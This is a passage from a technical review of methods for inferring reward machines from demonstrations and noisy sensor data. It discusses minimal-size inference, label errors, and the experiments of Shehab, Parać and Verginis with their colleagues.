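The penalty for each extra node depends on how the observer describes machines. The calculation above counted all 1,681 four-node tables separately, although each machine that fits all four pairs appears in six of them, with the nodes renamed. Counting those six as one lowers the penalty for four nodes, so the observer should choose two only if p is above about 3 per cent. If the observer instead sets the penalty as though stuttering machines were also possible, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent. When labels have a 2 per cent chance of error, an observer who counts the six tables as one will therefore choose four nodes, while either of the other two conventions leads to the true machine.

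The choice of propositions matters even more. If the robot's log had a proposition that became true when door a was first used and stayed true afterwards, the reward would depend only on the current proposition. The smallest machine for the same task would then have one node instead of two.

Li, Tromp and Vitányi show in *Sharpening Occam's Razor* that when a bound on the number of examples needed depends on the length of the hypothesis, a redundant format can inflate it. They replace this length with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis. That removes the dependence on format up to a constant, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so an observer still has to use a particular format. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider the dependence on format unavoidable, since some representations of a problem make it easier to learn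 than others.

### Finding the smallest machine

Even after the observer has chosen a measure of size, the smallest machine may be hard to find. Xu and colleagues derive the NP-completeness of their problem from Gold's 1978 theorem about finite automata, which are machines that accept or reject sequences. With negative examples, the difficulty can be shown directly, because any network of points, some of them joined by lines, can be turned into a problem of finding the smallest machine. Each point becomes a proposition, which on its own is a prefix of length one and can lead from the start to any node. Each pair of joined points gets a negative example. Choosing a node for each prefix is then the same as choosing a colour for each point so that joined points differ, and the smallest machine has as many nodes as the network needs colours. Finding that number is a standard NP-hard problem.

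Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a nearly minimal automaton, meaning one whose size is within a fixed power of the smallest. For example, no such method can guarantee a size of at most the square of the smallest, which would be 100 nodes if the smallest has 10, or even the cube, which would be 1,000. This blocks the obvious way of applying the theorem of Blumer and colleagues to automata, because the theorem needs an efficient method for finding a nearly minimal hypothesis.

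Longer hypotheses also require more data. Under Li and colleagues' length-based bound, a learner that always returns a hypothesis as short as the true one, at 32 bits, needs about 444 correct examples for ε = 0.1. If the length of its hypotheses may grow with the square root of the number of examples, it needs about 197,000.

Minimising disagreements is also computationally hard. Angluin and Laird prove it NP-complete even for rules that are just lists of conditions that must all hold. For a broader class of rules, they give an efficient method that tests each clause separately instead of searching for the best whole rule. Transition tables can't be split up this way, because the node a prefix reaches depends on all the transitions leading to it.

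These are worst-case results, and many reward machines have only a handful of nodes. For the patrol, a SAT solver solves the problem exactly in under a second. The theorems matter more when an observer uses a faster heuristic on a large task, because the heuristic may return a machine much bigger than necessary, and the observer may mistake the extra nodes for structure in the task.

### Wrong labels with a small model of their own

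Preferring small machines removes errors that have no pattern, because a machine would need a separate exception to fit each one. It may not remove a systematic error, because a few nodes can be enough to describe the pattern.

Suppose the floor behind door b is wet, and the robot steers differently once its wheels have been there. Wet wheels don't affect its reward, but its behaviour now depends on whether it has used door b as well as door a. A four-node machine that records whether the robot has used each door satisfies all the resulting wrong pairs. It is one of the four machines that exact SAT found in the original example.

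Choosing the shortest description doesn't prevent this. With the weights above, two extra nodes add 5.23 to the description length, and a label with a 2 per cent chance of error has a weight of 3.89. Two wrong pairs that fit the same four-node machine are therefore enough to outweigh the extra nodes. As the log grows, further pairs like these increase the penalty for leaving out the wet wheels, while the penalty for the extra nodes stays the same.

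A fixed penalty per node also makes it more likely that the inferred machine omits a rarely reached node, such as the emergency stop mentioned earlier. If the total weight of the pairs that depend on that node is less than the penalty for including it, the machine with the lowest total penalty leaves it out.

### A prohibition that the smallest machine merges with success

Another danger arises even when every label is correct, as the block-stacking task of Shehab and colleagues shows. The robot should build two configurations in order without building a forbidden one. The true machine has four nodes: start, first configuration built, success and violation. Success earns a reward of 1 on every later step, while the forbidden configuration earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The robot moves at random after either outcome, so no negative example separates the success node from the violation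 node.

Shehab and colleagues obtained 24,763 negative examples from exact policies for prefixes of up to eight propositions. The solver took about half a second. Three nodes were enough, and the three-node machine was unique up to renaming. It has one final node instead of separate final nodes for success and violation.

The smaller machine can still represent the prohibition, because the rewards on the transitions into the final node can differ. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Shehab and colleagues use, a reward of 1 on every future step is worth 100. The smaller machine can give a reward of 100 once for completing the task, 0.2 once for the forbidden configuration and nothing afterwards. The robot then has exactly the same incentive to avoid the forbidden configuration as it has under the true machine. Someone who looks only at the transitions will see both events lead to the same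 node and may conclude that they are equivalent in the task, so the rewards need checking as well.

The smaller machine does not distinguish having succeeded from having failed, and searching for a larger machine does not recover that distinction. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, with prefixes of the same length, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions. The true machine is one of them, but nothing in the data favours it. The researchers conclude that longer prefixes are necessary to recover the four-node machine uniquely. Longer prefixes could eliminate some of the alternatives, but they cannot single out the true machine. The three-node machine matches the robot's behaviour at every length, so adding an unused fourth node to it always gives another solution.

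With demonstrations in place of exact policies, the prohibition becomes less certain still. Shehab and colleagues simulated runs of 20 steps, set the threshold α to 0.05 and allowed three nodes:

| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,771 | 4 |

The four solutions are two distinct machines, each appearing twice with its nodes named differently. One is the three-node machine inferred from the exact policies. In the other, the robot stays at the same node when it builds the forbidden configuration after the first configuration. Using a thousand times as many demonstrations did not eliminate this second machine.

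One comparison that would do so is between a robot that returns to the first configuration directly and one that returns to it after building the forbidden one. Shehab and colleagues attribute the lack of such evidence to the robot's random moves after the violation, which seldom bring it back to the first configuration within a run. Their settings suggest an earlier obstacle, because a robot that has built the first configuration gives up a reward worth about 100 if it then builds the forbidden one. In the entropy model with weight 1, a move that is worse by even 50 has a probability below one in 10²¹. A million demonstrations from an optimal robot would therefore almost certainly contain no violation at that stage, and so no return from one.

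This problem does not appear when the input is an exact policy, because the policy includes what the robot would do even after prefixes it almost never produces. A log contains only what happened, so the better an agent respects a prohibition, the less data its log contains about what follows a violation. The smallest machine then handles those missing cases in whatever way needs the fewest nodes. An observer who has to know whether a prohibition exists should therefore list all the machines that minimise the objective, or come close, and check whether they agree about the forbidden event.

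Where the two machines disagree, changing the environment can show which is right, as in the experiments that Amin and Singh propose. Suppose the observer adds a button that gives a reward of 50 once and cancels all later task rewards, but leaves the robot free to move. Under the true machine, the robot would not press the button after success, because it would lose 100, but would press it after a violation, when it has no task rewards left to lose. Under the three-node machine with one-off rewards, it would press the button in both cases. To test the robot's behaviour after a violation, the observer would have to build the forbidden configuration for it.

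## What the experiments on demonstrations show

Shehab and colleagues tested their method on finite data from a simulated block-stacking task, a simulated robot arm and recordings of real mice. Only the robot arm experiment tests whether MAX-SAT can handle wrong pairs, because the block-stacking data appear to contain none and the mice's true reward machine is unknown.

### Block stacking

In the simpler of the two block-stacking tasks, a robot has to build three configurations in order, which takes a machine with three nodes. The three blocks and three piles allow 60 configurations, and each of the nine actions names a pile to take from and a pile to put onto. Shehab and colleagues computed the optimal policy, sampled runs of 20 steps from it, and gave the resulting pairs to exact SAT at α = 0.05:

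| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 456 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

Every three-node machine appears twice, because its two nodes other than the start can swap names, so the last row leaves only the true machine. At 5,000 demonstrations there was one rival. It differs from the true machine in a single transition, where a certain proposition moves the rival to another node but leaves the true machine at the same node. Going from 5,000 to 100,000 demonstrations added 1,661 pairs without reducing the number of solutions. The number of pairs is a poor guide to how much the observer has learned, because only a pair inconsistent with the rival can exclude it.

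Exact SAT kept the true machine, so all 6,242 pairs were correct, even though α was 0.05, fifty times looser than the loosest setting for the robot arm. The simulator drew every action from probabilities that depended only on the configuration and the node, so chance was the only possible source of error. With nine actions and equal numbers of visits, the sharper bound given earlier implies that two equal policies pass this test by chance less than once in 800,000 comparisons. The second task, with the forbidden configuration, also produced no wrong pairs. These experiments therefore show the effect of missing pairs, and soft constraints would not have changed the results.

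### The robot arm

The arm experiment uses a modified version of Reacher, a standard simulation of an arm with two joints. The arm has to reach a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order, each in a different quarter of the arena. Shehab and colleagues allowed five torque levels at each joint, which gives 25 actions. They trained a controller for 20 million steps with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding it only for being close to the current target. While recording, they switched the target as soon as the arm reached the previous one. The arm therefore behaved as though it were following a reward machine, although neither the training nor the simulation used one.

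The dataset contains a million runs of 160 steps each, an average of about nine visits to each of the arm's 17.4 million states. At α = 0.001, the test requires at least 50 visits to the same state after each prefix, so the accepted pairs must come from a small, frequently visited part of the state space.

Because the true machine is known, the researchers could count the wrong pairs. The last two columns follow from their percentages:

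| α | Accepted pairs | Share wrong | Wrong pairs | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,472 | 1.90% | 28 | 1,444 |
| 0.0001 | 1,193 | 1.67% | 20 | 1,173 |
| 0.00001 | 882 | 1.36% | 12 | 870 |

Exact SAT found no solution. MAX-SAT found four at every threshold, made up of two machines with two namings each. Shehab and colleagues then used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs, and the solver returned the same two machines. So with soft constraints, the wrong pairs did not change which machines the solver found on this task.

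Tightening the threshold was much less effective. Going from the loosest setting to the strictest removes 16 wrong pairs but also discards 574 correct ones, and the 12 wrong pairs that remain still cause exact SAT to exclude the true machine. The strictest setting loses 40 per cent of the correct pairs and 57 per cent of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguishes between them. The minimum number of visits rises only from 50 to 60, so the loss of so many correct pairs suggests that a large share of them had only just enough visits to pass before.

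As we saw earlier, chance is very unlikely to have produced these wrong pairs, and the block-stacking results also suggest that it did not. Coarse bins are not an obvious source either, since the simulation sampled every action at the centre of a bin. One possible cause is a mismatch in timing. If the simulator used the arm's exact position to judge whether it had reached a target, but the logged proposition came from the bin, the arm could have changed targets slightly before or after the log showed it. This is a guess, because Shehab and colleagues do not discuss the cause.

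### Why two machines remain

Both machines remain after the wrong pairs are removed, so the wrong pairs are not the reason there are two machines instead of one. The log must lack a correct pair that would distinguish them.

Each of the two machines has two namings, so each has three nodes. The true machine satisfies every pair left after the cleaning, so if it also has three nodes, as a task with three targets suggests, it must be one of the two. The other machine also satisfies all the correct pairs. The two still tie when the wrong pairs are put back, so the other machine must break all 28 wrong pairs, as the true one does. Better weights therefore couldn't decide between them, because both break exactly the same pairs.

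The difference is probably in what happens when the arm touches a target out of turn. This should be rare because the controller heads for the current target, yet the test needs dozens of such visits to a single state. More runs might settle the question, as they did for block stacking between 100,000 and a million demonstrations. It would probably be quicker to start the arm where it has to cross a red target to reach a blue one.

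If the event can never happen in this arena, the two machines are policy-equivalent and no experiment there can tell them apart. The choice between them would then matter only if the machine were used in a different arena. Shehab and colleagues correctly call the two machines the best achievable from their dataset, but they don't say which of these explanations applies.

### Mice in a maze

The mouse data come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which mice roamed for seven hours in a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day. For them, a port at one dead end gave a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds.

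*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice. Shehab and colleagues took the same 200 trajectories, each 22 steps long, and labelled every location as water port, home or neither. With α = 0.001 and at most two nodes, they found a single machine. They interpret it as describing a mouse that first seeks water and, after reaching the port, explores or goes home.

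There is no true machine to check against, so the best available test is whether other methods agree. Ashwood and colleagues let the reward change smoothly over time, and found that the water port is the most rewarding place at first but home becomes more rewarding after about six seconds. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) instead assumed sudden switches between fixed goals, and found a "thirsty" goal followed by a "tired" one, in which the mouse returns to the entrance and stays there. Both results support a change from seeking water to going home.

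Shehab and colleagues cite both studies for the exploring part, but neither supports it. In both, a goal of exploring appeared only in the mice that were not short of water. When Rosenberg and colleagues looked at the whole night, they did see thirsty mice explore, for 84 per cent of their time in the maze and after about 90 per cent of their drinks. Selecting similar trajectories probably explains the difference, because direct trips to the port and back resemble one another far more than wanderings do. The two-node machine may describe such trips well but not what a thirsty mouse usually does.

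The number of nodes is also uncertain, because Shehab and colleagues set the limit of two themselves and report no held-out test. Two other studies support that limit. Ashwood and colleagues found that predictions of 40 held-out trajectories improved little beyond two reward maps, and Zhu and colleagues found that two goals gave the best balance of fit and number of parameters. However, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) reports three interpretable goals in thirsty mice from the same maze experiment. Its model also predicts held-out behaviour better than an earlier method that likewise lets switching depend on history, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73.

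A more basic problem is that a mouse's direction of travel could produce the same machine. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice strongly prefer to carry on through a junction instead of turning back, and that while exploring, their choices depend on the current location and about three earlier ones. The reward machine analysis uses only the current location as its state. At the last junction before the water port, a mouse on its way in often turns towards the port, but a mouse that has just left the port seldom goes straight back. The test would then accept a pair whose prefixes differ in whether the mouse has reached the port, even if the visit had not changed what the mouse wanted.

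Shehab and colleagues could have used the mice that weren't short of water as a control, but did not. An observer could pick a dead end that those mice visited often, label it as if it had a water port, and run the same analysis. If the analysis again produced a two-node machine, a second node would not be evidence of quenched thirst. Adding the previous location to the state would also help, but it would leave fewer visits for each comparison.

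The label for the port is similarly doubtful because it records that a mouse arrived, not whether it drank. Many visits fell within the 90-second pause and gave no water. If the second node represents a mouse that has drunk, behaviour should differ after visits with and without water, but the propositions do not distinguish these visits.

We can be less confident in the inferred rewards than in the transitions. The mice left most of the maze unvisited, so about 92 per cent of the estimated action probabilities were zero. The reward calculation uses the logarithms of these probabilities, and zero has no logarithm, so Shehab and colleagues raised every probability below 0.05 to 0.05. The rewards for the unvisited parts therefore depend on this substitute value rather than on the mice's behaviour. This may partly explain the poor fit to the recordings noted earlier.

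### How far the claim reaches

Shehab and colleagues write that MAX-SAT "consistently infers the smallest set of consistent reward machine models" despite wrong pairs. The "smallest set" means the fewest candidate machines that the data allow, not the machines with the fewest nodes. They cite the arm experiment as evidence, and the claim holds in that experiment. They were also right to compare the result with the one from cleaned pairs, because this separates the effect of wrong pairs from that of missing ones.

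"Consistently" is too strong for one task and one log. The three thresholds are not three independent tests, because any pair that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one. The 882 pairs are all among the 1,193, which are all among the 1,472. The mouse experiment has no known answer, so it can't add support, and the researchers do not report how many pairs it produced or how many of them the machine breaks.

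The error rate was also low, with only 28 wrong pairs at α = 0.001. A rival machine could therefore beat the true one only if it violated at most 27 of the 1,444 correct pairs, and a machine that gets the order of the targets wrong would probably violate far more. The result is weak evidence about logs in which 10 or 20 per cent of pairs are wrong, or about distinctions that rest on only a few pairs.

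The only competing method was exact SAT, a weak one. A more informative comparison would include exact SAT on only the best-supported pairs, and MAX-SAT weighted by the strength of the evidence. It would also leave the number of nodes unspecified, since an observer with real data has to choose it.

The experiments also leave out most of the errors that a real log would contain, such as misread propositions, demonstrators who changed goals, and hidden influences like a low battery.

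The patrol task would be a good place to fill these gaps because it is small and has a known answer. A researcher could add increasing numbers of wrong pairs to the 7,264 correct ones and count how often MAX-SAT still returns the true machine. The wrong pairs would be random in one version and would all fit the same rival machine in another. Comparing the two would show how much lower an error rate MAX-SAT can tolerate when the errors are consistent with one another.

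## When the observed events themselves are misread

Shehab and colleagues' method compares prefixes and assumes that every recorded proposition is correct. In practice, the propositions come from a camera, a floor sensor or a trained classifier, any of which can miss an event or register one that never happened. Each error changes every later prefix in the same run.

### What one detection is worth

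Suppose that an event happens at 5 per cent of steps and that its detector is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the event has happened. In 1,000 steps the event happens 50 times, and the detector reports 45 of these. It also gives 95 false alarms in the other 950 steps. Only 45 of its 140 reports are therefore true, as Bayes' rule confirms:

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{detection}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.95}\approx 0.32$$

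This is the posterior, the probability of the event given the reading. If the detector gives a negative reading, the posterior is 0.6 per cent, so negative readings are much more reliable than positive ones.

When an event is rare, even a very good detector gives many false reports. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use a simulated office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. If a coffee sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time reports a detection, the posterior probability that a coffee machine is there is 0.65.

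A longer run is also more likely to contain a misreading. If each reading is independently right with probability 0.9, ten readings are all right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The simulated office has eight propositions to check at every step, so even if each is read with 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of reading ten steps without error is only about 45 per cent.

### Random misreadings cause systematic wrong pairs

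In the two-door example, the machine records only whether the robot has ever used door a. Suppose the robot picks doors at random, and in a certain cell of the hall it always goes left if it has used door a and right if it hasn't. The detector names the wrong door 10 per cent of the time.

After a single recorded b, the robot has actually used door a in 10 per cent of cases. After ten recorded b's, the chance that it used door b every time is 0.35, so it has used door a at least once in 65 per cent of cases. The observer therefore sees it go left in 10 per cent of visits after the short prefix and 65 per cent after the long one. The gap is 1.1, and with four actions the test at α = 0.001 accepts this wrong pair once there are 68 visits to each history.

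The check for repeated letters would catch that pair, because both prefixes reduce to b, but it would miss {a, aba}. The probability that the robot used door a is 0.9 after a recorded a and 0.991 after a recorded aba. The test accepts this pair at about 2,500 visits to each history, although both prefixes lead to the same node.

Although the detector errs at random, the wrong pairs are systematic, so a longer log contains more of them. An observer who knows the detector's error rate must still treat the prefix as uncertain to avoid the problem.

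### How PROB-IRM learns from uncertain events

Parać and colleagues do this in PROB-IRM, a method for an agent that learns a task by trying it. The method relies on the exact success, dead-end and incomplete tags mentioned earlier. An observer who only watches someone else's behaviour has no such tags, but PROB-IRM still shows how to learn a reward machine from uncertain propositions.

The method first replaces each sensor reading with a posterior, so the log might contain "coffee with probability 0.8" instead of "coffee". It calculates the posterior for each proposition from that proposition's own sensor alone.

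It then samples definite examples from these probabilities. It randomly sets each proposition at each step to true or false according to the posterior, and repeats this to get several possible versions of the same episode. Suppose a robot has delivered coffee, and the posterior is 0.8 both for the coffee and for the office. Out of 100 samples, on average 64 contain both events, 16 only the coffee, 16 only the office and 4 neither. All 100 carry the tag "success". Identical samples become one example with a larger penalty, so more likely versions count for more. Parać and colleagues considered giving each episode one example weighted by an overall probability, but this could represent only the most likely version.

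The next step uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that accounts for a list of examples. Here the rules describe the machine's transitions, and fixed background rules describe how any machine reads a sequence. A machine covers an example if it accepts a successful trace, rejects a dead-end trace, or does neither for an incomplete one. The program, called ILASP, looks for the rules H with the lowest score:

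$$\text{score}(H) = \text{length}(H) + \sum_{e \text{ not covered by } H} \text{penalty}(e)$$

In the coffee example, the correct machine requires coffee and then the office, so it fails to cover 36 of the 100 samples. A simpler machine that accepts any visit to the office fails to cover only 20, so an agent that had seen only successful deliveries would learn the wrong machine. To learn the correct one, it also needs episodes in which the robot entered the office without coffee and nothing happened. These must outweigh both the 16-sample difference and the penalty for the extra rules.

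Part of the difficulty comes from leaving the outcome out of the posteriors. A successful delivery proves that the robot had coffee, so 36 of the 100 samples describe something that cannot have happened. The learner can't correct them in advance, because it doesn't yet know that the task requires coffee.

### Acting on a belief about the node

While it acts, the agent doesn't know which node its machine has reached, so it keeps a probability for each one. At every step it considers each possible combination of node and set of propositions, follows the machine's transition, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to the same node. With the 99 per cent coffee sensor, one detection changes the agent's belief from near certainty that the machine is at the start node to 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for the start node.

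This belief also determines when the agent learns a new machine. In the exact method of Xu and colleagues, the agent relearns after a single episode that contradicts the machine. With noisy sensors, it would relearn after every false alarm. PROB-IRM instead averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigned to each episode's actual outcome, and relearns when this average exceeds a threshold. (The 2024 text reverses the inequality.) At the later default threshold of 0.6, relearning begins when the geometric mean of these probabilities falls below about 55 per cent. The agent then discards its policy and starts training on the new machine.

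To speed up training, the agent also receives potential shaping, the extra reward from the first section that leaves the best policy unchanged. A node's potential is the number of nodes minus its shortest distance to success, and the agent averages these potentials over its belief. In an example with four nodes and γ = 0.9, the belief moves from the start node to an even split between "has coffee" and success. The potentials of these three nodes are 3, 3 and 4 respectively, so the extra reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

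In that example, the start node and "has coffee" have the same potential because the machine also allows success in one step when the coffee and the office are in the same cell. Fetching the coffee therefore earns no more shaping reward than standing still. Shaping gives extra reward for partial progress only if the machine has no such shortcut.

### The same form as MAX-SAT, with different weights

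The score has the same form as the earlier weighted MAX-SAT objective, which penalised broken labels and the number of nodes. Here the penalties are for uncovered examples and the length of the rules, respectively, so a machine with few nodes but complicated transitions can receive a larger penalty than one with more nodes but simpler transitions.

Outcome tags, like recorded rewards, constrain a machine more than negative examples do. Even a machine with a separate node for every prefix cannot fit two identical traces with different tags, so some errors can be detected however large the machine is.

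The penalties also differ from the log-odds weights derived earlier. Let q be the share of an episode's samples that a machine gets wrong. Apart from adjustments to the penalties, PROB-IRM adds up q over the episodes, whereas the most probable machine minimises the sum of −ln(1 − q). The two nearly agree when q is small, but at q = 1 the second sum is infinite, so a single such episode rules the machine out. PROB-IRM adds only a limited penalty for that episode, which is safer if the sensors are less accurate than stated.

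In the 2026 version, the penalties also add up to a fixed total, the penalty budget, however long the log is. Parac and colleagues illustrate a consequence with a robot that succeeds by reaching either A or B. Their budget is 10, and each transition in a machine adds 6 to its score. After one success at each place, the two examples carry a penalty of 5 each. A machine that accepts only A scores 11, which is 6 for its transition plus 5 for missing B, and one that accepts both scores 12. The learner picks the lower score, so it leaves out B.

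A thousand successes at each place would give the same answer, because the penalties would still be 5 and 5. A fixed budget can therefore permanently omit a real part of the task. With the log-odds weights, the evidence for B would grow with every visit and soon justify the extra transition.

If visits are uneven, the learner can also switch back and forth between machines. With two successes at B and one at A, the penalties are about 7 and 3, and the learner selects the machine that accepts only B. More visits to A reverse the choice. Parac and colleagues show that the switching can continue forever even with perfect sensors. They consider this unlikely in practice because each switch needs more new data than the last, and the hundredth would take about 500 million episodes.

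### What the 2026 version adds

The 2026 version draws ten samples from each episode and divides each penalty by the number of examples with the same tag, so that successes, dead ends and incomplete episodes have equal influence. A robot that moves at random hits obstacles more often than it succeeds, so without this correction the first machine learned only to avoid obstacles.

The learner also adds examples generated from its current machine and gives them a quarter of the usual weight. A trained agent repeats its best route, so valid alternatives become rare in the log and start to look like noise. In one of the harder tasks, these examples made training much faster.

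The search allows up to ten nodes from the start, because a solution exists at every size when the examples are soft. A new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better.

Parac and colleagues tested the method in the simulated office and in WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball that must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They compared it with an exact learner that treats every detection as true, and with a recurrent neural network that learns its own memory. The main tests used sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8:

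| Task | PROB-IRM | Exact learner | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Succeeds at all levels | Succeeds only without noise | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Succeeds at all levels | Succeeds only without noise | Fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Succeeds only without noise | Fails |
| Touch red, green, blue | Succeeds at all levels | Much worse with noise | Learns slowly |
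| Red before green, blue at any time | Succeeds at all levels | Much worse with noise | Learns slowly but succeeds |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan | Succeeds at all levels | Fails even without noise | Fails |

The exact learner failed on the last task because the training set-up gave it many conflicting episodes at once and the solver ran out of time, not because of noise. The exact learner also has neither soft examples nor a belief about its node, so the comparison changes two things together.

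### How noisy the sensors really were

Parac and colleagues choose the sensor's accuracy so that the posterior after a detection equals the stated confidence. They describe a confidence of 0.8 as a 20 per cent error rate, but with two coffee machines in 108 cells, it requires a sensor that is right about 99.5 per cent of the time. A confidence of 0.9 requires about 99.8 per cent. A sensor that was right 90 per cent of the time would be far noisier than any in these tests, and would give a posterior of only 0.15.

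In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where both the coffee and mail sensors were. In the 2024 experiments, which included a sensor confidence of 0.5, Parać and colleagues found that their agents often matched agents with a handcrafted machine. The exceptions were the coffee-and-mail task at 0.5 and the A, B, C, D task at 0.8 and 0.5. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, training at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical confidence was about 0.75.

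Longer tasks were also harder. At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and failed badly with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to having too few error-free successes. If each required event appears in a sample with probability 0.8, all appear in 51 per cent of samples for three events, 41 per cent for four and 33 per cent for five. At four events, samples missing exactly one event are as common as complete ones.

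The solver's running time rose as well. For the A, B, C, D task, the solver took about 0.2 per cent of training time with perfect sensors, but 27 per cent on average at 0.8 and 75 per cent in the worst case.

A more realistic test replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 scores, which combine missed events and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.95 for mail to 0.59 for obstacles. Agents with learned machines then did only slightly worse than agents with the correct machine, but neither group solved the coffee task well, because knowing the correct machine did not make up for poor classifiers.

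### Thresholds against beliefs

A simpler approach is to treat a proposition as true whenever its posterior exceeds a threshold. Both versions of the work tested this on the coffee task with all sensors at a confidence of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 discarded every detection, so the agent learned nothing. Keeping beliefs avoids the choice of threshold.

The agent's success at 0.7 is more interesting than its failure at 0.9. Parać and colleagues attribute the success to the agent identifying every proposition correctly, but at a posterior of 0.8, one detection in five should be false. The agent accepted all of these false detections and still did well, which suggests that, at least on this short task, the tolerance for contradictory examples mattered more than the belief about the node.

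The belief calculation also wrongly treats each step as a new chance that the event happened. Suppose the robot stays in the cell where its sensor reported coffee, and the posterior remains at 0.65. After three such steps, the belief that it has coffee rises to 0.96. The belief should have stayed at 0.65 if the readings all repeat one mistake, or risen above 0.999 if they are three independent readings of the same cell.

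Steps without a detection cause a similar drift. With the 99 per cent sensor, a robot that has had no detections in 500 steps would still assign a 9 per cent probability to having coffee. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated readings but saw little practical effect in their experiments.

### Good performance with the wrong machine

All these results measure how much reward the agent earns, not whether it has recovered the right machine. In the coffee task with all sensors noisy, agents with learned machines did better than agents with the correct one. The correct machine allows success in a single step if coffee and office coincide, so false detections gradually build up a belief that the task is complete, and the episode may end too early. The learned machine slowed this build-up, which made it better for acting with those sensors even though it described the task less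 accurately.

A low budget can also produce a machine that is too small. In the coffee-and-mail task, budgets of 100 and 200 produced machines that did not solve the task reliably. Higher budgets worked better but gave more variable results, and Parac and colleagues chose 3,200.

A reward machine can also be wrong even when it fits every trace. Suppose the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. The shortest reward machine that fits the traces then includes only the office, and nothing the robot does in that building can contradict it. Leaving out the coffee would matter in a building with another route to the office. Parac and colleagues point out that noise might help, because a missed coffee detection means the two events no longer always appear together.

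### Beliefs about places

In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis and colleagues have the agent track the probability that each proposition holds in each state, rather than at each moment, and update it with each new reading. If the event in the first example were tied to a fixed place, its probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.32 after one detection, 0.81 after two and 0.97 after three.

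Each detection multiplies the odds by the detector's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, and each silent reading multiplies them by the corresponding ratio for silence. The order of the readings therefore makes no difference. Verginis and colleagues found their formula too complicated for a proof that the belief converges to the truth, so they plotted it for 500 random detectors in each of four cases. The logarithm of the odds gives a simple argument. If the proposition holds, the average change per reading is

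$$h\ln\frac{h}{f} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-f}$$

where h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. This quantity is positive whenever h and f differ, so with independent readings the belief tends to 1. The same argument with the roles reversed takes it to 0 if the proposition does not hold. Even a detector that is usually wrong is useful if the observer knows its error rates.

With a systematic error, such as the sensor that misses every entry through the unlit door, further visits only strengthen the false belief.

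To learn the machine, the agent marks every proposition with a probability of at least 0.5 as true, then applies the exact SAT method of Xu and colleagues to the recorded rewards. If its current beliefs differ enough from those behind the map it is using, it adopts the new map, discards the machine and the stored episodes, and starts again. Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy if episodes are long enough and the map becomes correct after finitely many episodes and stays correct.

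The threshold for a restart was very low in the experiments. A change in belief from 0.90 to 0.99 would trigger one, even though the map would stay the same. Restarting only when the belief in some proposition crossed 0.5 would avoid this.

### A wrong map that no machine can fit

Until the map is correct, there may be no machine for the solver to find. Verginis and colleagues use a grid with two rows and five columns. The robot earns 1 for taking coffee to the office without hitting an obstacle. The coffee is in the second cell of the top row, the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row, and there are obstacles in the second and third cells of the bottom row. Suppose that the map is correct except for one false obstacle, in the fourth cell of the top row. Two routes then produce the same log:

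| Route | Third cell | Fourth cell | Propositions in the log | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the top row, then down | Top row, third column | Top row, fourth column (false obstacle) | none, coffee, none, obstacle, office | 1 |
| Down one column earlier | Top row, third column | Bottom row, third column (real obstacle) | none, coffee, none, obstacle, office | 0 |

(The paper uses a different second route, whose log matches only if we drop blank and repeated entries.)

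No machine of any size can fit two identical sequences with different rewards, so the solver would keep adding nodes without success. Verginis and colleagues therefore limit the number of nodes and keep the last machine that worked.

The researchers saw the harm done by a bad map in tests on house floor plans, where the task was to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. In one version, the agent started with random beliefs and never updated them. Inference took so long on 12 of the 75 floor plans that they left those plans out.

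Some mistakes in the map are harmless. If the task accepts either coffee or water and the sensor reads water as coffee, a suitable machine still exists, because the task never requires telling the two apart.

PROB-IRM would still return a machine despite the contradiction between the two routes. It would accept the penalty for one of them, normally the one with less weight. If the robot took the top route more often, the machine might treat obstacles as harmless. The agent of Verginis and colleagues instead returns to the doubtful cell until the false obstacle disappears from its map, which removes the contradiction.

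Parać and colleagues note that beliefs about places become useless if the layout changes between episodes, and that repeated visits are hard to count in continuous environments. They suggest the two approaches could be combined.

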